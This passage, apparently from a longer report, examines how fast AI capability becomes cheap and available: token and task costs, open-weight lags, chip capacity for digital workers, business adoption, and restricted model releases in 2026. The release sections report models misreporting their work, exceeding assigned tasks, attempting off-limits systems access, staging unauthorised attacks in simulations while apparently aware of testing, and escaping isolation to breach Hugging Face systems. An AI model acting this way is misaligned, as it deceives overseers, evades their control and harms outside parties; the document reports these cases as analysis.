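Firms get most of these savings only if they change models. Zhu found that the list price of a model already on sale fell by only about 7% a year. Nearly all the improvement came when a new model offered more capability at a similar price, as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano did in 2025. A firm that has spent months checking one model for use in its accounts may be slow to replace it.

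### Why a finished task may not get cheaper

Firms care about the price of finished work, which can rise while the price of a token falls. A task's cost is its input tokens times the input price, plus its output tokens times the output price. *EEGAgentBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that analyse brain recordings, applies this formula to list prices from mid-2026. GPT-5.6 Sol cost $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, while DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.435 and $0.87.

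Coding agents use a lot of input because they feed the same material into the model again at every step, as *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) explains. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the agent has gathered 100,000 tokens after 50 steps, but the model has processed 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50), or about 2.6 million. At GPT-5.6 Sol's price, that costs about $13. A 100-step task requires about 10 million tokens and costs $50, so doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the cost. Providers discount text the model has recently processed, but agents remain much more expensive than chatbots even with the discount.

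Models that reason before answering may also generate orders of magnitude more tokens than ordinary models on the same test, according to *The Reasoning Tax* (2026). If the price per token falls tenfold but a new model uses 100 times as many tokens, the task costs ten times as much. Something like this has happened at the frontier, where Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of getting the record score on a test rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, even as the cost of matching an old record fell.

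Zhu could not establish that the price of a finished task had fallen at all once he adjusted for quality. This result is weak evidence against Epoch AI's 13-fold estimate, because he had token counts from only one date and for only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch AI's analysis. He accepts that his data can't test the larger decline.

A bill may also rise because the model is doing a bigger job. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that models at their 50% time horizon cost about 3% as much as the human labour they replace, and that this share has not risen as the tasks have grown longer. In *Compute as People*, caseymilkweed similarly estimates that models cost less than 10% as much as a software engineer on tasks they complete reliably.

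The saving is smaller once a firm pays for failed attempts and checking. Suppose a person charges $1,000 for a ten-hour task, and a model costs $30 per attempt. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success, the firm needs two attempts on average, for $60. But if a person charging $100 an hour spends an hour checking each attempt, the total is $260. Checking accounts for $200 of that, so cheaper tokens could reduce the total by at most $60.

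The philosopher Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning makes new tasks possible largely by teaching models to use longer outputs well, so users pay for those outputs every time. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* accepts much of this and adds that harder tasks often need more steps anyway. But it argues that reinforcement learning has probably become much more efficient since OpenAI's first reasoning models. The precedent of GPT-3.5 is a little too encouraging, because GPT-3.5-level answers were short. A month of human-level work would need a great many tokens, so it could be expensive even if each token were very cheap.

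### Open-weight copies

An ability becomes much harder for one company to control once a model with published weights has it. Anyone with enough hardware can then run a copy, and several hosting companies can compete to offer the same model. Users can also keep a copy after the developer stops supporting it.

Epoch AI's price data show roughly how long this took for earlier models. Each row below lists an open-weight model that matched a closed model's score.

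| Closed model | Test | Open-weight match | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Science questions | Mixtral 8x22B, April 2024 | 13 months |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | MMLU | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 16 months |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | Science questions | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 8 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | Science questions | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 6 months |

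Four comparisons are too few to show that the delay is shrinking. The delays of six and eight months fit the range of "a few months to a year" that Gundlach and colleagues take from earlier work by Epoch AI, but open models took slightly more than a year to match GPT-4. Test scores can also understate the delay, because a developer can match a rival more easily on a published exam than on customers' varied work.

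A model run at home has to be small enough for its weights to fit in the computer's memory. Even at half a byte each, the 405 billion weights of Llama 3.1 405B need about 200 gigabytes, while a good consumer graphics card has 24 or 32. Gemma 2 27B, with 27 billion weights, needs about 14 gigabytes at the same precision. It matched GPT-4 on the science questions in June 2024, 15 months after GPT-4's release. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* puts the usual delay at a year or less for open models that run on a consumer card.

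Many of the best open models now use a design called mixture of experts, which uses only some of the weights to produce each token. This reduces computation, but all the weights still have to be in memory, so the design lowers prices at hosting companies more than it helps people with a single graphics card. Gundlach and colleagues found that in November 2025 open models offered the best value at low and medium prices, while closed models had the best scores.

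A year's delay is short compared with the time firms take to reorganise, but AI improves a lot in a year. If time horizons double every four months, a model a year behind the frontier can do tasks only an eighth as long. The delay could also grow. Developers of open models can train them on a closed model's answers, a method called distillation, but only if they have access to the closed model. Companies held back some of their strongest models in 2026. Several leading open models also come from China, where computing power is scarcer. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's AI data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

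If these delays held for human-level AI, an open model would match the first released one about six to 16 months later. It would probably need a data centre at first. A version that runs on a consumer card might follow a few months after that, but only if a model that small can have human-level ability, which can't be inferred from GPT-4's precedent.

### How many AI workers the chips could run

Anyone who downloads a model's published weights still needs chips to run it. The number of AI workers that can run at once is the total capacity for inference divided by the capacity that one worker uses. *Counting AGIs* estimates the number this way and compares it with the 135 million full-time workers in the United States in 2024. If the first human-level programs needed so much computing power that only a few could run, the world would hardly change at first, whereas a hundred million of them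 would be more like a second American workforce.

A full-time digital employee uses far more computing capacity than a chatbot user. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) points out that today's AI tools spend most of their time waiting for instructions, but a digital employee would work continuously through the day. A company that serves hundreds of millions of chatbot users may therefore have the computing capacity for far fewer digital employees.

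Memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its memory, is a reasonable measure of total capacity. To generate each token, the chip must read the weights the model is using, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. One reading can serve many users at once, so a single chip can produce thousands of tokens a second. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put the combined bandwidth of the world's AI chips at 70 million terabytes per second in March 2026. An H100 reads 3.35 terabytes per second, so this equalled about 21 million H100s. If half of this capacity was used to run models for users, that was equivalent to roughly 10 million H100s.

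The number of tokens each chip produces can be estimated from prices. An H100 might cost $2.50 an hour, the figure Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used. At DeepSeek's price of $0.87 per million output tokens, the chip would have to produce about 2.9 million tokens an hour to cover that cost, ignoring income from input tokens. At that rate, ten million chips would produce about 3 × 10^13 tokens an hour.

The last step is to divide by one worker's token use. The first row assumes 5,000 tokens an hour, the rate of a person typing without a break, and the other rows add tokens for hidden reasoning, drafts and failed attempts.

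| Tokens generated per hour of work | Total compared with typing | Workers running at once |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1 time | 6 billion |
| 50,000 | 10 times | 600 million |
| 500,000 | 100 times | 60 million |
| 5 million | 1,000 times | 6 million |

Heavy reasoning can therefore shrink the workforce from nearly the world's population to less than London's. Each program could work 168 hours a week, compared with a person's 40, so 6 million of them would be equivalent to about 25 million full-time employees. But a frontier model may need much more hardware per token. GPT-6 Astra's output costs 57 times as much as DeepSeek V4 Pro's. Some of the difference is profit, but if Astra needed ten times the hardware per token, every number in the last column would be a tenth as large.

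Other estimates fall in the lower half of the table. caseymilkweed calculates that an H100 can do an hour of expert labour in half an hour, on tasks that models can already do. At that rate, ten million chips would support 20 million workers at once. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) thought that OpenAI alone had enough capacity for "tens of millions" of digital workers on a narrow set of tasks (*How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*). Epoch AI's text uses a figure of about 7 million. By October 2026, Epoch AI was arguing that the chips then planned or under construction could support more AI agents than the United States has workers.

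Agent use at AI companies is a reason for caution about the higher numbers. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of agent work each day in October 2026, and giving every full-time American worker the same amount would cost about $324 billion a day at list prices. Companies' investment in AI infrastructure was approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. List prices include a profit, and most jobs need fewer tokens than AI research, but these factors would have to lower the cost enormously before agents could work on that scale.

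However, Epoch AI found that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to late 2026, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips have improved especially in memory and in the connections between chips, which matter more for inference than arithmetic speed does. In the third quarter alone, Broadcom shipped TPUs (the AI chips it makes with Google) equivalent to 2 million H100s. If capacity kept growing 4.6-fold a year, 7 million workers would become 32 million after one year and about 700 million after three.

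That pace might not last. The leading AI developers have been able to increase their computing power faster than the world total by taking a larger share of it, and much of it still belongs to other companies. Epoch AI notes that once the leading developers have most of it, their computing power can grow only as fast as chip production, and that speeding up production from nearly $1 trillion a year would take dramatic economic changes.

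Developers may also want the chips for something else. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* gives two reasons to doubt forecasts that assume a company will train a human-level AI researcher on a large cluster and then run millions of copies on it. A company that wants to train a better successor still needs the cluster for experiments and training, and customers who pay for inference will compete for the rest. Open-weight models have an advantage because their users can run them on any suitable chips that are available.

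### Use at work

Wide availability has not yet led to equally wide use. In the Census Bureau's regular survey of American businesses, the share using AI rose from about 18% in November 2025 to about 22% in July 2026. At that rate, about half a percentage point a month, it would reach 50% in early 2031. GPT-4-level models had been selling for under 20 cents per million tokens for nine months by November 2025, so price can hardly explain why four in five firms were not using AI.

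The Census figure counts a florist with two employees the same as a bank with 200,000, and it doesn't measure how much work the AI does. In August 2026, Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reported a survey of 1,106 employed American adults, carried out with the polling company Ipsos. One in five said AI now did work they had once given to a colleague or contractor. Workers can make this switch even if their employer has no plan for AI, and it is a stronger sign of change than occasional use of a chatbot.

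AI's effects should appear fastest in programming, since the models are good at it and programmers adopted them early. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI had increased coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases by only 30%. Downloads showed no corresponding increase, so users gained much less than the growth in code would suggest.

A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose writing code takes 36% of the time needed for a release, and planning, testing and review take the rest. If coding becomes 2.8 times as fast and nothing else changes, a release takes 0.64 + 0.36 / 2.8, or 77% of the original time, so the same team can produce 30% more releases. Even if coding took no time, it could produce only 56% more than it did originally. The 36% is chosen to match the result, so the model doesn't prove that the other stages are responsible, but the share is plausible.

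Progress has also been slow partly because of what the models can't do. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2, on real tasks from its own staff. None met its standard for an employee. Firms that have not replaced staff with AI may therefore be judging it correctly. If so, their caution is weak evidence of how they would respond to a program that did meet the standard.

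### Whether human-level AI would spread faster

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the economy over decades, because people and institutions adapt slowly even when a technology improves fast. They use the electrification of factories as a precedent. In a steam-powered factory, a large engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. Owners who replaced the engine with an electric motor but kept the shaft gained little. The big gains came after owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work, which also meant changing jobs, training and management.

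A firm that gives its staff a chatbot and changes nothing else is much like the owner who kept the shaft. Sarma and colleagues, who class Narayanan and Kapoor as economic sceptics, list other causes of delay, including regulation, opposition from workers and the cost of reorganising. Firms often become less productive at first, while they spend time and money on reorganising, and see the benefits later, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) treats gradual change, the loss of many jobs and the creation of new ones as three possible futures for work, and notes that all three could happen together.

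The main objection is that human-level AI could do much of the work of installing itself, whereas an electric motor could not redesign a factory. The AI could read a firm's records, learn its software, write the code to connect its systems and answer the staff's questions. Firms also know how to take on a new employee without changing their buildings or management, and a program that works through email, documents and calls could join in a similar way. Digital workers at different firms could also share what they learned, as Denain and colleagues note, though that would require the continual learning that models still lack.

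This objection is persuasive for the technical part of adoption. It also makes today's AI a weaker precedent, because people have to reorganise work around the weaknesses of current models and would have to do less of this for a program without those weaknesses. For example, if slow testing and planning explain Demirer, Musolff and Yang's result, a human-level program could do that work too.

But it is much weaker where the delay comes from a person's decision. A hospital may need a regulator's permission, an insurer may refuse to cover a program's mistakes, and a manager may not want to give the program access to the payroll. AI could prepare the application or explain the risks, but it couldn't make the regulator or the manager agree. Some evidence, such as whether a program's audits hold up a year later, also takes time to collect however clever the program is.

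Competition could shorten these delays. An established accounting firm might take five years to reorganise, while a new firm could use AI for most of its work from the start and charge half as much. Customers could then switch to the new firm, except for services where the law requires a qualified person to take responsibility.

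## Models whose release was restricted in 2026

The price of GPT-4's abilities started to fall once OpenAI began selling the model. In 2026, however, Anthropic and OpenAI each built models that they kept from the public, shared with a few organisations or sold with some abilities blocked. The first human-level program might likewise exist for some time before ordinary firms can buy it. How long they wait would depend on why its developer held it back and how soon someone else could build an equivalent.

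### From internal use to published weights

A finished model can become available in five steps, each of which gives more people access or unblocks more of its abilities.

| Step | Who can use the model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's staff | GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Selected partners | Organisations the developer chooses | Claude Mythos in spring 2026 |
| Public access with some functions blocked | Anyone who pays | GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 |
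| Full access | Anyone who pays, with nothing specially blocked | None of the models above |
| Published weights | Anyone with enough hardware | Llama 3.1 405B |

According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), each version of Astra had to pass tests of its behaviour before OpenAI's staff could use it. OpenAI then restricted its use for a period before making it more widely available inside the company as a coding agent.

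Even partners don't necessarily get full access. OpenAI's Daybreak programme is for people who defend computer systems, and Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes its two tiers as of August. Daybreak Blue offered GPT-5.6 Sol without the separate software that normally blocks risky security requests. Daybreak Red offered GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less often. In a test using advanced security requests, the ordinary Sol answered 1.5%, the Blue version 2% and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95%. Removing the software made almost no difference because Sol itself still refused many of these requests, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*.

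### Anthropic's Mythos-class models

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in spring 2026 and said it was too dangerous to release publicly. The Verge Today's *Openai daybreak security ai* (2026) describes it as a security-focused model that Anthropic shared privately through the Project Glasswing initiative. At least a few unauthorised parties also got access.

Anthropic later released a single model of this class under two names, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, with different safeguards. Products with different abilities may therefore share the same weights, so a product's name is a poor guide to what its developer has built. The public could use Fable 5.1 by the start of September, so people waited at most about half a year for some version of a Mythos-class model.

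Safeguards also make public models harder to measure. When OpenAI compared its own model with the later Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, it left out nine tasks on which Fable had switched to a substitute model, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). If safeguards caused the switches, leaving those tasks out is a fairer test of Fable, because counting them would have measured the substitute's ability instead. But a customer with one of those tasks would still have received the substitute's work.

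### OpenAI's decisions about Astra

OpenAI delayed one Astra model and shelved the next within two months, for different reasons.

| Date in 2026 | Decision or release |
|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that Astra may have reached its highest risk level for cybersecurity |
| 1 September | OpenAI confirms the rating and says it plans to release Astra soon |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra goes to selected organisations, with paying customers to follow within days |
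| 28 September | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 29 September | OpenAI releases the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra goes to paying customers on launch day |

OpenAI published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) in August, one day after concluding that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" level. A model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. OpenAI also planned to have government agencies and independent organisations test the model before release.

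OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that people could misuse the model and that the model could take harmful actions nobody had authorised. OpenAI judged its safeguards good enough to sell Astra, but limited advanced security work to a small group of testers, with Daybreak Blue to follow. The first customers got the model less than four weeks after the August announcement. OpenAI had earlier previewed GPT-5.6 with partners, too, before releasing it more widely.

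The blocks can affect people who have nothing to do with security. OpenAI warned that its checks might slow or stop legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks. If the monitoring software pauses a task in ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task that a firm runs through its own software stops. Such stops could interrupt the long, unattended work that a human-level program would do.

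OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done and tended to go beyond its assigned tasks without checking back (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users. Because that bar applies to release, outsiders can't tell from the decision whether OpenAI's staff kept using the model.

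According to thezvi, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol a day after the shelving and advertised it as nearly as intelligent as Astra at a fifth of the price. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI planned to keep using the same base model and to reward the correct behaviour in further training. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, so customers had waited two and a half to seven weeks longer than planned by the time GPT-6.2 Astra arrived. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists the new model's token prices as 20% below GPT-6 Astra's.

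It is less clear that OpenAI fixed the fault. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the new model behaved about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. A similar problem was one of the reasons for shelving GPT-6.1. Because the comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, it doesn't show how much OpenAI improved on GPT-6.1.

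The new model was cheaper and easier to buy, but access to its advanced security functions became narrower. At launch, OpenAI planned to offer reduced refusals only to the smaller group approved for Daybreak Red. Its *Deployment safety* page also lists a report on GPT-6 Cyber, whose name suggests a successor to GPT-5.6-Cyber.

### How long restriction can delay availability

A company that restricts its own model can't control when someone else publishes the weights of an equally good one. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in July 2026 that two leading open-weight models trailed the frontier by four to seven months on cybersecurity tasks. How long a restriction can delay public access to a capability depends on which event starts that lag.

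The lag starts when the closed model is created if developers of open models make the same discoveries independently, but only when it is released if they need to study it or train on its answers. The table uses AISI's range to show how many months after the closed model's creation an open-weight equivalent would appear.

| Time between creation and release | If the lag runs from creation | If the lag runs from release |
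|---|---|---|
| None | 4 to 7 months | 4 to 7 months |
| 3 months | 4 to 7 months | 7 to 10 months |
| 12 months | 4 to 7 months | 16 to 19 months |

In the middle column, a company that waits a year to release its model gains little secrecy, because an open-weight equivalent appears at least five months before the release. In the last column, every month of restriction delays the open-weight copy by a month. In that case, a company that never released its model could hold others back until someone found another way to build it.

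Restricting a model's release probably slows rivals somewhat. OpenAI strengthened GPT-6.2's protections against unauthorised distillation, which suggests that it thinks access to a model helps rivals copy it. But within months of Anthropic announcing Mythos, which it kept from the public, OpenAI had a model whose security abilities it considered dangerous. This is some evidence that a strong competitor can catch up without a public release, but weaker evidence that open-weight developers can, since many of them have fewer chips.

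The meaning of AISI's figure also depends on when the count starts. If AISI counted from release, and the closed models it compared had already existed for three months by then, the open models would be seven to ten months behind the best models in existence. AISI's range covers only cybersecurity. On general tests, open-weight models took up to 16 months to match some earlier models.

For most users, the restrictions on Astra delayed access by much less than these figures suggest. A bookkeeper with a paid ChatGPT account could use Astra soon after its September launch, because OpenAI had blocked security functions that bookkeeping doesn't require. Dangerous functions might be harder to block separately in human-level AI, since a program that matches people across intellectual work can also do the dangerous parts of that work. A fault like GPT-6.1's would affect every use, because even a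 bookkeeper needs to know what the program has done.

### Dating abilities by public releases

Outsiders often learn of an ability only when a company releases a model that has it. If every model came out three months after its creation, the trend outsiders see would have the right slope but run three months late. With time horizons doubling every four months, the best internal model would have a horizon about 1.7 times as long as the best public one (2^(3/4) ≈ 1.7). A forecaster who knew the delay could correct for it by moving every date three months earlier.

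A changing delay is harder to correct for because it changes the measured rate of progress. Suppose the best model's time horizon doubles every four months for two years. The first model is released one month after its creation and the last seven months after. Outsiders then see six doublings over 30 months and measure a doubling time of five months. They underestimate the rate of progress while the delay grows, and will overestimate it if the company later shortens the delay.

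METR's study of Anthropic showed that counting unreleased models can raise an estimate of how fast AI is improving. Peter Wildeford, whom thezvi quotes, says AI companies use their models with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users do, though the figure is only a rough impression. Insiders might get results that the public can't, even from the same model, because they can run far more copies of it.

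Companies could reduce this problem by publishing measurements of models they have not released. thezvi reports that OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested this as a way to track progress and agree on its pace. A base model has finished only the first stage of training, and perplexity measures how poorly it predicts the next token, so lower is better. Regular publication would give forecasters an earlier signal than product launches. But they would still have to trust the company's figures, and lower perplexity doesn't directly show which jobs a model can do.

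### Arguments for and against restriction

The main argument about misuse is that defenders need time. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a period in which AI gives defenders an advantage that may not last. If only trusted organisations have the strongest model, they can find and repair flaws before attackers get a similar model. A lag of four to seven months helps with flaws that defenders can repair in that time. It helps less with problems such as weak access controls and underfunded maintenance, which OpenAI acknowledges have persisted for decades.

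Unreliable behaviour is a reason to restrict a model even when every user means well, but it is hard to test for. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol tried 56% of the time to get into off-limits systems instead of doing its task, while GPT-6 Astra never tried. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model. But AISI published simulations on 28 September in which Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*).

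Astra often seemed aware that it was in a simulation, so neither result shows how often it would misbehave in real use. OpenAI had already warned, in a note added to the system card on 9 September, that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability. The disagreement supports caution about release and suggests that a company's own tests are not enough to decide when that caution is no longer needed.

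One objection to restriction is that it concentrates access. Axios reports that Daybreak lets companies such as IBM, Cisco and Accenture build OpenAI's security models into their own products and services. A small security firm without approval would have to compete using weaker tools, and a hospital might have to buy protection from one of the approved companies. If developers restricted a human-level program in the same way, approved companies could have an advantage in nearly every kind of desk work.

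Withholding a model from customers also doesn't prevent accidents while the developer is testing it. In July 2026, during internal security tests, OpenAI's models got past the controls that were supposed to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Restriction can also hide progress, because the developer can still use the model for research out of public view. This matters more as models get better at research, and GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that it rates "High" for AI self-improvement.

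Jackson thinks OpenAI was probably right to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra but that governments, not companies, should make such decisions. Some customers responded to the shelving by promising to switch to Anthropic, and companies that are behind have strong reasons to release their models quickly. Together, these pressures make a persuasive case that voluntary restrictions may not last. Government assessment could make restrictions more consistent, but it might lengthen the wait for release.

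### Slower releases and slower development

A restriction on release affects forecasts differently from a slowdown in development. Slowing development delays both when a model first exists and when the public can use it. Restricting the release of a finished model delays only public use, and could even bring the next model forward if the company does research on chips that would otherwise have served customers.

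In 2026, OpenAI paused certain frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, and it did not restart one large training run until 28 August. Pauses of that length would probably move a forecast by weeks at most. A forecast that assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, such as the AI Futures Project's, could reasonably ignore them.

A longer slowdown would undermine forecasts that assume developers keep working at full speed. If developers in December 2026 needed eight more months at full speed to build a superhuman AI researcher, the forecast date would be August 2027. If they all agreed to work at half speed, they would need 16 months, until April 2028. A further four months of restricted release would delay public access until August 2028. The original forecast could still have been sound, because it assumed no slowdown.

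By early December, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had published a second essay on pacing AI development, and OpenAI had promised its own proposals. Both companies were still selling new frontier models.
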